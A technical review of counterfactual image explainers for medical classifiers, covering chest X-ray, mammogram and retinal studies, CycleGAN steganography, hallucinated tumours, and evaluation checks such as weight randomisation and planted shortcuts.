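Hospital X-rays often show pacemakers, tubes and screws, and GANs tend to leave such things out. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a segmentation network to label the objects in 10,000 generated scenes and compared them with real photographs. The generators drew fewer people, cars and fences than appeared in the photographs. They drew the church or bedroom without the missing objects, rather than blurring or distorting them, and the average picture still looked good.

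One explanation, from *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018), is that GAN training can penalise implausible images heavily and omissions only mildly. Suppose 5% of X-rays show a pacemaker, and a generator never produces one but is otherwise perfect. The paper discusses a measure of how far the generated images diverge from the real ones, and on that measure the generator's penalty is $\log(1/0.95)$, or about 0.05. The penalty would be unlimited for a generator that produced things no real X-ray contains.

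The usual reconstruction loss does little to preserve small objects such as pacemakers, because it averages the error over all pixels. A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 pixels, so erasing a pacemaker of 30 × 30 pixels, with an error of 0.5 at each, adds less than 0.007 to the average. Getting the brightness of the whole image wrong by 0.01 would add more.

The 2019 explainer used this kind of loss. For the 2023 version, Singla and colleagues replaced it with

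$$\mathcal{L}_{rec}(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{\sum S_j(x)\,|x - x'|}{\sum S_j(x)} + D_{KL}\big(O(x) \,\|\, O(x')\big)$$

$S_j$ comes from a segmentation network that marks the heart, the lungs and the background. The loss averages the error within each region separately, so errors in the heart are no longer averaged with the background pixels. $O$ is a detector that draws boxes around devices in the original X-ray, then estimates the probability that each box still contains a device in the reconstruction. If that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss for the box is about 1.8, compared with 0.007 for the same erasure under the old loss.

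The new loss roughly doubled the preservation of screws and other hardware, and did less for pacemakers.

| Device still detected in the altered X-ray | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 52% | 40% |
| Other hardware | 63% | 32% |

By this count, almost half the pacemakers still disappear. Singla and colleagues attribute this to the detector, which is only 80% accurate. But they apply the loss only to reconstructions of the original X-ray, not to the altered one that the user sees, so a generator can remove the pacemaker from the altered X-ray and restore it in the reconstruction. The detector that scored the images also helped train the explainer, which if anything inflates the result.

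If a pacemaker disappears from a counterfactual X-ray, the user may wrongly think that removing it flipped the prediction. To find out whether the classifier used pacemakers, Singla and colleagues took 300 X-rays with a pacemaker and a positive prediction for cardiomegaly, erased the device and filled the gap from its surroundings. The classifier's output changed by 0.03 on average. They conclude that the pacemaker has no influence, which is probably right for most of these patients. But the test is weak for X-rays the classifier was already sure about. A substantial drop in the score that the classifier converts into a probability, such as from 5 to 3, lowers the probability only from 0.99 to 0.95.

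### Desired score, actual score and image quality

Singla and colleagues compared their explainer with xGEM and a CycleGAN. xGEM searches the latent code of an image-generating network until the prediction flips. The CycleGAN was trained on 2,000 X-rays that the classifier scored above 0.9 and 2,000 that it scored below 0.1, with no classifier term in its losses. Their own explainer had at least 25,000 training images, which gave it an advantage unrelated to its design.

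They calculated the flip rate using only X-rays with a score below 0.2 or above 0.8, and counted a flip only if the score moved by more than 0.8. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the mean and spread of a network's activations on two sets of images. A lower distance is better. The table gives this distance as a multiple of the CycleGAN's, first for X-rays pushed towards the finding and then for X-rays pushed away from it.

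| | Singla and colleagues | xGEM | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, cardiomegaly | 91% | 91% | 43% |
| Flip rate, effusion | 97% | 97% | 49% |
| Flip rate, oedema | 98% | 66% | 57% |
| Distance, cardiomegaly | 4.3 / 2.4 | 12.5 / 5.6 | 1 / 1 |
| Distance, effusion | 3.7 / 3.4 | 9.2 / 10.1 | 1 / 1 |
| Distance, oedema | 1.9 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 3.5 | 1 / 1 |

The distance measures image quality by comparing altered X-rays with the originals, so a generator that changed nothing would get a perfect zero. This makes the CycleGAN's excellent score less impressive. The residents later complained that they often could not see any change in the CycleGAN's images.

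The flip rate leaves out every X-ray with a score between 0.2 and 0.8, but a second check covers them. Singla and colleagues sorted the test X-rays into five groups by original score, generated all ten versions of each and plotted the classifier's average output against the requested output. In every group, the average rose roughly in step with the requested score. But a radiologist looks at one patient's images at a time, and the averages don't show how far those images stray from their targets.

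Unlike Katzmann and colleagues, they also retrained the explainer with each loss removed in turn, and the effects roughly matched each loss's intended purpose. Without the loss that ties the image to the classifier, the flip rate for cardiomegaly fell from 91% to 43%. Without the adversarial loss, the rate was still 89%, but the images looked much less like X-rays. Without the reconstruction loss, the explainer preserved only 19% of pacemakers.

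One of their tests concerns faithfulness more directly. They subtracted the version at $c = 0$ from the version at $c = 1$ and used the size of the difference at each pixel as a saliency map, so opposite changes cannot cancel as they can in the published lung-nodule map. They then removed pixels in order of importance, filled the holes from the surroundings and recorded how fast the classifier's output fell. The output fell faster with this map than with the gradient-based heat maps they tested. The map therefore marks places the classifier is sensitive to, but we can't tell from this test whether the classifier responds to the change drawn there, such as a wider heart. Singla and colleagues also warn that the classifier behaves inconsistently once an image has lost many pixels.

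### Heart width and fluid at the lung base

To assess the altered X-rays in medical terms, Singla and colleagues measured two signs that radiologists use. The first was the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. A value above 0.5 suggests cardiomegaly. For effusion, they looked at the costophrenic recess, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the chest wall, which becomes blunted when fluid collects there. A detector trained on 300 hand-marked X-rays of each kind scored how healthy each recess looked. They did not use this detector to train the explainer.

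| Average | Real, predicted negative | Real, predicted positive | Negative pushed to positive | Positive pushed to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiothoracic ratio | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Healthy-recess score | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

All four shifts go in the medically expected direction and are statistically significant. Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on clinically relevant features.

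The measurements don't establish that conclusion. The discriminator compares generated images in the top bin with real X-rays from that bin, which show wide hearts on average. A generator trained to pass this comparison will widen the heart even if the classifier responds only to, say, tissue density. Any reasonably accurate classifier gives higher scores to patients with wide hearts, whatever features it uses to recognise them. So the shift shows that the classifier's scores correlate with heart width in these patients, and that the explainer has learned to reproduce this correlation in its images.

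Singla and colleagues set the classifier's score and measured how the width of the heart changed. They call the average shift the causal effect of the clinical measure on the classifier's task, but to measure the effect of heart width on the score, they would have had to widen the heart, leave everything else unchanged and run the classifier again.

We would learn more if the cardiothoracic ratio did not change, because heart width could not be responsible if predictions flipped while hearts stayed the same size. The cardiomegaly results partly fit this pattern. When the explainer changed X-rays from negative to positive, the ratio rose by an average of only 0.03 in the paired comparison, less than a third of the gap between real negatives and real positives. The standard deviation of the change was 0.07. If the changes followed a bell curve, the heart got no wider in at least a third of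 these X-rays, even though Singla and colleagues had included only images whose predictions had flipped. They interpreted the result as a sign that small changes in the ratio are enough to flip a prediction, but something else in the image could also have caused the flip. When the explainer changed X-rays from positive to negative, the ratio fell by an average of 0.14, so the altered hearts ended up narrower than those of real patients with negative predictions.

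The effusion figures also contain an inconsistency. For X-rays changed from positive to negative, the reported rise in the recess score is 0.19, which lies outside its reported confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.18. There is little doubt that the score rose, but the size of the rise is approximate.

### What twelve residents thought

Twelve radiology residents, all at least a year into their specialist training, took an online survey about cardiomegaly. Each saw six X-rays: two that the classifier scored above 0.8, two between 0.4 and 0.6, and two below 0.2. For every X-ray, they gave their own diagnosis, saw the classifier's, and said whether they agreed. Then they rated how well they understood the classifier's assessment, first without an explanation and then with each of three in random order: a saliency map, a video loop of the CycleGAN's two images, and a video of the graded series.

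The ratings run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and each average covers 72 answers. Three of the questions made sense only for the videos.

| Statement | No explanation | Saliency map | CycleGAN | Graded series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the system made this assessment | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| The changes are related to cardiomegaly | | | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| The images look like a chest X-ray | | | 4.55 | 4.24 |
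| The images look like the same patient | | | 4.51 | 4.14 |

Only the graded series significantly improved residents' self-rated understanding over no explanation, by 0.58 points ($p = 0.018$). Its 0.41-point lead over the saliency map was not significant, so the study does not establish that residents understood the classifier better with the series than with the map. The CycleGAN was significantly better at producing realistic images and preserving the patient's identity, while the graded series was significantly better at showing changes related to the disease.

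The fifth question asked which explanation had helped most. Singla and colleagues write that 57% of the answers named the graded series, but their results table lists an average of 0.24 for that series. The 57% figure is more likely to be right because, combined with the other averages in the table, it would give a test statistic of about 25, close to the published 21.5, while 0.24 would give about 3.5.

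The design favoured the explanations because the condition without one always came first, and asking people again whether they understand, just after showing them an explanation, encourages a higher answer. This can't account for the graded series' whole gain, because the saliency map and the CycleGAN had the same advantage and gained only 0.17 and 0.10. However, the graded series may also have been helped by a difference map. One of its questions refers to highlighted regions in a heat map, so the residents apparently saw such a map next to the video, and the CycleGAN's questions mention nothing similar. The analysis also treats the 72 answers as independent although they come from twelve people, which could make the $p$-values too small or too large.

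The bigger problem is that the residents rated their own understanding and nobody tested it. Mertes and colleagues at least had their participants predict the classifier's answers. In this study, a resident who was confident in a wrong idea of how the classifier worked would have scored a 5. The comments suggest that this happened. When they saw no explanation, residents justified a feeling of understanding in 23 answers by pointing out that the classifier was right, or by assuming, with nothing on the screen to support it, that the classifier measured the heart against the chest as a radiologist would.

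The same expectation affected how residents rated the explanations. In 23 answers, they found the saliency maps correct but incomplete, often because the maps highlighted the middle of the heart and not its border, where radiologists measure. The graded series showed the border moving, and in 33 answers residents reported better understanding with it. This may be because the series was more faithful than the saliency maps, or because it matched what the residents already believed.

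The residents also noticed changes unrelated to heart size. Differences in density, contrast or similar properties came up in 17 answers about the graded series and 17 about the CycleGAN images. Singla and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned a shortcut and call for a closer analysis. These differences, together with the small change in heart width, make a shortcut worth investigating, but the generators might have added the differences themselves. Copying only the change in brightness into the original X-ray and running the classifier again would help to show which explanation is right.

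The survey would have been more useful if the residents had recorded their diagnosis and whether they agreed with the classifier both before and after seeing the explanation. They recorded these only beforehand, so their answers cannot show whether the video changed anyone's mind, or whether it did so when the classifier was wrong.

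## Generators that add or hide findings in mammograms and retinal images

The residents who noticed changes in density on the altered X-rays could not know whether the classifier or the generator had caused them. Low training losses do not show which one did. A cycle loss can be low because the generator has hidden a copy of the original in its output, and a discriminator can accept an image as real because it contains a tumour that the patient does not have.

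### A photograph hidden in a map

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. It turned photographs into maps, then rebuilt the photographs almost completely from those maps. This should have been impossible, because a street map leaves out most of what an aerial photograph shows, such as trees and roof colours, so many different photographs fit the same map. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map had only plain grey there, yet the rebuilt photograph had every dot in place.

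The dots were in the map, but too faint to see. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast, areas that had looked blank turned out to be full of fine variation, which a real map lacked. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture is called steganography. To find out how the network stored the message, they added noise $z$ to the generated map and measured how much the rebuilt photograph changed. With $G$ as the generator that draws maps and $F$ as the one that draws photographs, the measure is

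$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z} \lVert F(G(x) + z) - F(G(x)) \rVert_1$$

$V$ came close to its maximum once the noise reached 3 of the 256 brightness levels, a change no viewer would notice. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that shifted neighbouring pixels together did little harm, so the message must lie in tiny differences between them.

The hidden information was also not always confined to the location of the feature it encoded. When a tree was pasted into a photograph, the map changed faintly far beyond the tree's position. A difference map of such an image, amplified enough to show faint changes, would highlight places where the photograph had not been altered.

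Chu and colleagues explain the behaviour by comparing it to an adversarial attack. For almost any map, they could find a faint change that made $F$ generate a photograph of their choice, and the change needed became smaller as training went on. The cycle loss trains $G$ to make such changes and $F$ to respond to them.

A generator that explains a medical classifier can also lower its cycle loss by hiding information in the image. Suppose one generator removes a tumour from a scan of 256 × 256 pixels and a second has to restore it. A convincingly healthy scan no longer shows where the tumour was, but the first generator can record the position in an invisible pattern. Identifying one of 65,536 pixels takes only 16 bits, and such a pattern can hold far more. If the second generator can reconstruct the original scan from the pattern, the cycle loss will be low even if the visible anatomy no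 longer matches the patient's.

The classifier receives the faint pattern along with the visible change. One could test whether the pattern matters by adding noise of about three brightness levels to both the original and the altered scan and running the classifier again. If the original keeps its prediction but the alteration no longer flips it, the faint pattern was at least partly responsible for the flip. The lung-nodule and pneumonia studies left this question open.

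### Noise, filters and a separate channel

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, tried to train generators not to hide information about the original image in its translation. One defence adds random noise to the translated image before the second generator receives it, so that a faint hidden signal is lost. The other adds a discriminator that receives the original and its reconstruction in random order and is trained to identify the original.

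They tested both on frames from a video game, which the network had to turn into maps that give each type of object its own colour. The standard CycleGAN coloured one car as part building and part tree, then rebuilt the car perfectly. To measure how much information was hidden in the generated map, they replaced each of its colours with the nearest colour that real maps use, which removes faint variations. They then recorded how much worse the reconstruction became.

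| | Added error after wiping | Sensitivity to noise | Accuracy of the colour map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 22.6% |
| With noise | 9.2 | 94 | 24.0% |
| With the extra discriminator | 11.4 | 213 | 23.7% |

Both defences reduced the hiding a good deal and improved the translation slightly. The network with the extra discriminator still hid some details, such as road markings. Part of the gain might come from the lower weight the defended networks gave to the cycle loss, although Bashkirova and colleagues report that lowering this weight alone made the translations unreliable. In another experiment, they replaced one computer-generated actor with another in the same pose. Adding only noise, with the weight unchanged, reduced the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2.

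In that experiment, the standard network also unexpectedly hid information, even though each image of one actor has exactly one counterpart and so nothing needs hiding. Generators may therefore hide information even when two sets of scans are equally rich in detail.

*Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) removes the hidden signal by filtering out the finest detail in generated microscope images of cell nuclei, and it reports that other networks trained on the filtered images outline nuclei better. The filter would be riskier in an explainer for mammograms, because some early cancers show up only as specks of calcium, and it could remove small specks along with the hidden signal.

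*StegoGAN* (2024) lets the network keep the extra information separately in its internal features instead of in the pixels. It is meant for cases where one set of images contains a kind of object that the other lacks. An ordinary CycleGAN tends to add false objects of that kind, because its discriminator was trained on images that contain them.

### Tumours that come from the training mix

*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) showed that generators can add or remove brain tumours. The networks translated one type of MRI scan, FLAIR, into another, T1. Both types show the same brain, so a correct translation never adds or removes a tumour.

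The discriminator has no such rule. It learns how common each feature is in the real images, and an ideal discriminator outputs

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{real}(x)}{p_{real}(x) + p_{gen}(x)}$$

Suppose 90% of the real T1 scans show a tumour, but only half of the FLAIR scans do. A generator that translates every FLAIR scan correctly produces T1 images with tumours 50% of the time. If the discriminator's output depends only on whether a tumour is present, it is 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 for an image with a tumour and 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 for one without. The generator's loss, $-\log D$, is then 0.44 with a tumour and 1.79 without, so adding a tumour to a healthy brain lowers the loss by 1.35. The cycle loss adds a much smaller penalty. If the tumour covers 5% of the image and causes an error of 0.4 there, the penalty is 0.02, or 0.2 after multiplying by the usual weight of 10. The generator avoids even that penalty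 if it can encode the healthy original in a faint pattern.

Cohen and colleagues varied the share of T1 training scans with tumours from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. At each step they trained three networks: a CycleGAN, a conditional GAN that learns from matched pairs of scans, and a network without a discriminator that minimised the pixel error. They translated 300 new scans with all 33 networks and used a separate classifier to detect tumours in the results. With the CycleGAN, the share of translated scans classified as having a tumour rose with the share in the training set. It removed tumours when trained only on healthy T1 scans and added them when every T1 training scan had a tumour.

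The classifier's diagnoses varied less for the conditional GAN's images, but the GAN's pixel errors also changed with the mix. The network without a discriminator was the most stable, and it failed clearly only when it was trained without tumours and had to translate one. Even when the classifier diagnosed all 33 versions of a scan correctly, the tumour's size could vary between them.

The comparison puts the CycleGAN at a disadvantage because only it learned from two sets with different shares of tumours. Its rivals learned from matched pairs, which always have the same share. The classifier that stood in for a doctor was only 80% accurate, and Cohen and colleagues call their most extreme example a caricature. But the mechanism doesn't depend on extreme cases, and they recommend that doctors not interpret such translated images directly, though they don't object to using them as extra training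 data.

An explainer is supposed to add and remove disease, so a changed tumour is not in itself a fault. But the discriminator also rewards any other features that are more common in the target images. Two hospitals that train explainers for the same classifier on different mixes of patients could therefore get different images, and a radiologist might not notice that the patient mix had affected them.

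### Altered mammograms read by three radiologists

Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018), in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, wanted to know whether malicious software could alter mammograms without radiologists noticing. They trained a CycleGAN on 680 images (318 with suspicious masses and 362 without) from 334 patients. The study had no classifier to explain. Jarrel Seah, a researcher in Melbourne who was not involved, told Inside Science that the really interesting part was how few images the method needed.

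Three radiologists rated how likely each image was to show cancer and whether it had been altered. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which for cancer is the chance that a radiologist rates a random cancer image higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. For altered images, the correct answer was the diagnosis before the alteration, so a radiologist fooled by every alteration would score close to 0.

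| Image size and reader | Cancer, originals | Cancer, altered images | Spotting altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256, most affected reader | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 256 × 256, other two readers | 0.67 and 0.75 | 0.69 and 0.77 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| 512 × 408, reader 1 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| 512 × 408, reader 2 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| 512 × 408, reader 3 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.92 to 0.97 |

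With the small images, two readers could not tell which ones were altered, but the alterations did not make their diagnoses worse. The third reader's diagnoses became much less accurate, though the drop narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.06$). With the larger images, all three readers diagnosed the altered versions less accurately and recognised almost all of them as altered. The drop in accuracy was significant for the three readers combined ($p = 0.008$), but individually only for the third reader.

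Becker and colleagues attribute the better detection in the second round to the larger images, which made grid-like artefacts easier to see. But by then the readers had also learned the first round's results, the method and roughly which artefacts to expect. In the first round, they had been told only that a computer had modified some images. The study can't separate the effect of image size from the effect of this knowledge. Clinical mammograms have about a hundred times as many pixels as these images.

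The readers may also have been fooled more than the table indicates. Reader 2's values for the individual datasets are 0.39 and 0.43, which fit badly with the overall value of 0.59. The software used to calculate these figures can automatically reverse the scale when a reader does worse than chance, which would turn a true value of 0.41 into 0.59. The 0.63 in the first row may have been reversed in the same way.

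When such images are used as explanations, the training history matters as much as the ratings. The network first changed brightness and contrast, then the amount of glandular tissue, then skin thickness, and only then added or removed masses. It tended to place new masses on top of existing structures, such as an islet of breast tissue or a harmless calcification. Someone who stopped training early would have concluded that density, rather than masses, distinguishes the two groups. The same uncertainty about when to stop affects the lung-nodule explainer.

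### Retinal images guided by two classifiers

Diffusion models produce fewer visible artefacts. Ilanchezian and colleagues used one to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) in fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye. They also altered optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section.

To alter a photograph, the method adds noise up to step 500 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps, then removes it step by step. At each removal step, the diffusion model makes the image look more like a real retina, a classifier shifts it towards the desired diagnosis, and a distance penalty limits how far it moves from the original.

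The pull towards the diagnosis comes from two classifiers, an ordinary one and one trained to resist adversarial attacks. In outline, the training of this robust classifier minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \leq \varepsilon} D_{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the largest difference in predicted probabilities between $x$ and any disturbed image $x'$. Since faint patterns no longer affect this classifier much, raising its score takes a change large enough to see, such as a small haemorrhage.

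The ordinary classifier was right for 92.4% of the fundus photographs and the robust one for 90.0%. About 90% of the test photographs belonged to the class "healthy or mild", so always guessing that class would have done nearly as well. The gap was larger when accuracy was averaged over the two classes, with 80.7% for the ordinary classifier and 74.4% for the robust one.

If the robust classifier's gradient lies further than the permitted angle $\alpha$ from the ordinary classifier's, the method takes the nearest permitted direction. With $u$ as the ordinary classifier's direction and $r_\perp$ as the part of the robust classifier's direction at right angles to it, both scaled to length 1, that nearest direction is

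$$\cos(\alpha)\, u + \sin(\alpha)\, r_\perp$$

If the limit were 30°, the two parts would have weights of 0.87 and 0.50. A small enough step in this direction still raises the ordinary classifier's score for the desired diagnosis, so the image still explains that classifier at least partly. But many different changes could raise that score, and the robust classifier influences which one the viewer sees. For example, if the ordinary classifier relied on a faint texture left by one brand of camera, the altered photograph would probably show haemorrhages instead of the texture, because robust training discourages a classifier from using this kind of feature.

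The diffusion model also influences the edits. When only the ordinary classifier guided it, it removed lesions from diseased eyes but added almost none to healthy ones. Some of the removal may therefore come from what the diffusion model learned about normal retinas. It also could not draw the large lesions of severe retinopathy, which were rare in its training data. At the chosen strength of the distance penalty, 1.4% of the healthy photographs and 14% of the diseased ones kept their original prediction after editing.

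### What eye specialists could and could not tell

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers looked at sets of three images, two real and one generated, all supposed to have the same diagnosis. They had 20 seconds to pick out the generated one. For the fundus photographs they were right 36.3% of the time, with a confidence interval from 31.7% to 41.1%, and guessing would give 33.3%. If somebody truly recognises a share $q$ of the generated images and guesses the rest, the expected result is

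$$q + \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - q)$$

The upper end of the interval corresponds to a $q$ of about 12%, so any real ability to recognise these photographs was small. The images were only 224 pixels across, and Ilanchezian and colleagues had left out those that failed to flip the prediction.

The ophthalmologists did better than chance with every type of OCT scan. They picked out 66.7% of the scans altered to look healthy, which corresponds to recognising half of them and guessing the rest. In those scans, the diffusion model had often filled the cavities left by disease with normal-looking tissue without restoring the thickness of the retina, which ophthalmologists check.

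In another test, five ophthalmologists decided whether fundus photographs showed retinopathy that needed referral. They agreed with the intended diagnosis for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones. Ilanchezian and colleagues conclude that the alterations are clinically meaningful, and for these photographs they probably are. But the test used only 20 generated photographs, each of which more than five participants had earlier mistaken for real. As with the wider hearts in the chest X-rays, the generator could have learned these signs from its training images.

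### One generated face among three real ones

Experience with a disease may not help a doctor recognise a generated image of it. In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists four pictures of faces with vitiligo, a disease that leaves white patches on the skin. ChatGPT had generated one of the pictures from a one-sentence request, but the dermatologists did not know how many were generated. The last column of the table follows from the accuracies the paper reports.

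| Group | Called the generated image AI-made | Called a real photograph AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 9 residents | 8 of 9 | 12 of 27 |
| 19 senior dermatologists | 8 of 19 | 34 of 57 |
| 3 leading vitiligo experts | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |

Shapiro and colleagues tentatively suggest that experienced doctors recognise the disease so quickly that they don't examine the picture critically. The last column does not fit this explanation well, because the senior dermatologists were suspicious of most of the real photographs, and suspected them more often than the generated one. The three real photographs came from a stock-photo site and two web pages, and something about them may have misled the dermatologists.

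After learning the answer, all three experts pointed out that the hair in the white patches had kept its colour, which is unusual in vitiligo. The residents did not notice this and mentioned texture or a general impression instead. So the experts had the knowledge to recognise the error but had not used it.

The study used only one generated image, so the result could be specific to that image. The residents were also younger, so we can't separate the effect of age from that of experience. The image was not altered from an original scan, and no classifier was involved in making it, so the result is not direct evidence about explainers. A radiologist shown an altered scan can at least compare it with the patient's original.

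### What a realism score leaves out

Viewers can tell from obvious artefacts, like those in the larger mammograms, that a generated image may be unreliable. A better generator may produce no obvious artefacts and still make errors. If it adds a haemorrhage that the classifier ignores, viewers will not be able to distinguish it from any other haemorrhage by looking at the image.

Realism scores cannot detect this because they only compare generated images with real ones. The same images would get the same score whatever the classifier. In tests by Singla and colleagues, residents rated a CycleGAN's X-rays more realistic than the graded series, but most of the CycleGAN's images failed to flip the classifier's prediction.

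Selecting explainers for realism can remove useful evidence. Ilanchezian and colleagues compared their method with an older one that changes the photograph by following a robust classifier directly, without a diffusion model. Ophthalmologists identified 90.4% of the older method's images as artificial. In an earlier study, this method had made diseased eyes "healthy" by covering the lesions with artificial-looking blood vessels. Such an image is a poor picture of a healthy retina, but if the prediction flips, it shows a developer that the classifier labels an eye healthy when fake vessels hide its lesions. A diffusion model trained on real retinas would be unlikely to produce that image.

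A control image would help separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's. With a diffusion model, one can make this control by repeating the alteration with the same noise and distance penalty but without the classifier's guidance. If a lesion disappears in the control too, the diffusion model can remove it without that guidance.

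## Tests in which the right explanation is known in advance

A control image shows what a generator does to a scan when no classifier guides it. Researchers can learn more by keeping the same explainer and changing the classifier. Scrambling the classifier's weights should change the explanation, and if researchers have trained the classifier to rely on a mark they added, the explanation should show that mark. Most evaluations of generated images use easier checks.

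| Check | What a good result establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The altered images change the classifier's prediction | Which change was responsible, and whether anyone can see it |
| Graded response | The output follows the requested score in steps | Features the classifier ignores may grow along with the score |
| Closeness to the original | The explainer changed little | Invisible noise gets the best result |
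| Realism score | The images resemble real scans | Whether the classifier had any influence on them |
| Cycle reconstruction | A second generator can restore the original | The restoring information may be in a hidden pattern |
| Overlap with a lesion outline | The explanation marks what a doctor would mark | Whether the classifier uses that area |
| Scrambled classifier weights | The explanation depends on the classifier | Whether it shows the right feature |
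| Planted shortcut | The explanation reveals a feature the classifier relies on | Fainter or more diffuse shortcuts |

Some evaluations weaken or combine these checks. Katzmann and colleagues reported only a shift in the average output for their lung nodules. Kelly and colleagues counted a flip only if the image stayed within a set distance of the original.

An explainer can pass all of the first six checks and still mislead. Suppose a classifier relies on a faint scanner artefact, and the generator gradually removes a tumour along with the artefact. The classifier's output falls in steps until its prediction flips. The change is small, the altered scan looks real, a second generator can restore the original, and the altered area largely matches the radiologist's outline of the tumour. Anyone comparing the two images would conclude the classifier had responded to the tumour.

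### Scrambling the classifier

An edge detector marks the outlines in a picture without using a classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its output can look much like a saliency map. A map that follows the shape of an object may therefore reveal nothing about the network it is supposed to explain.

They proposed two tests. One compares explanations of a trained network with explanations of an untrained network that has the same architecture and random weights. The other trains a second network on the same images after shuffling all the labels, so that it cannot learn how the images relate to their true labels. With $E(x, \theta)$ as the explanation of image $x$ for a network with weights $\theta$, and $\tilde\theta$ as the scrambled weights, one measure of the result is the rank correlation

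$$\rho\big(E(x, \theta),\, E(x, \tilde\theta)\big)$$

A value near 1 means that the explanation ranks the pixels in almost the same order whether or not the network has learned anything. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists two other measures, structural similarity and a comparison of the edge directions in the two maps. It also describes a version of the test that randomises the network layer by layer.

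Adebayo and colleagues found that some widely used explanation methods depended on neither the model's weights nor its training data. The 2024 review gives guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as examples and notes that such methods had done well on other measures.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of this test also depend on the images and the task. If each picture contains one prominent object, a map may highlight that object for both the trained and the scrambled network. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. In one example, where that object was an espresso, the maps for the trained network marked only the espresso, while those for the comparison networks also marked the other region. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The paper still accepts that a method whose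 output does not depend on the model cannot help to debug it.

Some explainers that generate images use the classifier only during training, so scrambling it afterwards does not change their images. The generators of Katzmann and colleagues, GANterfactual and the graded chest X-rays all work this way. To test them, researchers would have to train new generators against the scrambled classifier. MoPaDi, and the method of Cohen and colleagues that shifts an X-ray's code, use the classifier's gradient to direct each alteration, so researchers could swap in the scrambled weights and run the explainer again.

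GANterfactual might do badly on such a test, because its discriminators would still reward the generators for adding and removing cloudy areas even if the classifier's output were meaningless. The lung-nodule generators use a mixed pool and get no such reward, so with a scrambled classifier they should leave the nodules almost unchanged or change them in ways unrelated to malignancy.

An explainer can pass the weight-randomisation test without being faithful to the classifier. For example, a program that turned the classifier's weights into random speckle would pass, because the speckle would change whenever the weights did.

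### Planting a shortcut

Accuracy alone often fails to reveal a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) points out that test images from the same source as the training images usually contain the same shortcut, so the classifier does well on both.

Sun and colleagues added three types of artificial confounder to chest X-rays and checked whether explanations revealed them. They tested five methods that explain an already trained classifier, and Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. Attri-Net and SHAP, which divides the classifier's output among the parts of the image, performed best. Attri-Net generates a counterfactual map for each finding and bases its prediction on these maps alone, so its explanations are closely tied to its predictions. But it can explain only its own predictions, so a hospital could not use it on a classifier it already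 has.

A planted shortcut can show that an explainer finds a feature the classifier uses. We also need a second classifier that does not use the feature, to show that the explainer would then leave it unchanged. The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a test could work.

Suppose researchers take 10,000 chest X-rays, half of them with pneumonia, and stamp a small white triangle in the corner of 90% of the pneumonia images. They train classifier A on this set and classifier B on the same X-rays without triangles. A classifier may not use a shortcut planted in its training data, so they test both classifiers on new healthy X-rays before and after stamping triangles on them. If A's average output for pneumonia rises from 0.10 to 0.85 while B's stays at 0.10, then A relies heavily on the triangle and B ignores it.

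We can then train generators to explain each classifier, using the stamped images both times, and use them to alter 100 stamped pneumonia X-rays so that the classifier labels them healthy.

| Explainer | Triangles removed, classifier A | Triangles removed, classifier B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the classifier | 95 | 3 | 92 |
| Has learned the data | 95 | 94 | 1 |
| Cannot draw the change | 4 | 3 | 1 |

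The explainer that has learned the data removes triangles because healthy X-rays in the training set never have them, so it would look as good as the faithful one if the test used only classifier A. If the test used only classifier B, the explainer that cannot draw the change would look faithful.

The discriminator's design probably matters a great deal in this test. GANterfactual's discriminator for healthy lungs would be trained on no real images with triangles, so it could learn to classify any image with a triangle as generated. The generator would then learn to erase triangles for both classifiers. In a mixed pool, 45% of the images would have a triangle, so a triangle would be little evidence that an image was generated.

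An explainer that leaves the triangle in place for classifier A can still be right, because if A also responds to cloudy lungs, clearing them may be enough to flip some predictions. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to use healthy X-rays that A calls pneumonia only after the triangle is stamped on them. The triangle is then the whole reason for the wrong prediction, and the unstamped X-ray is the correct counterfactual image.

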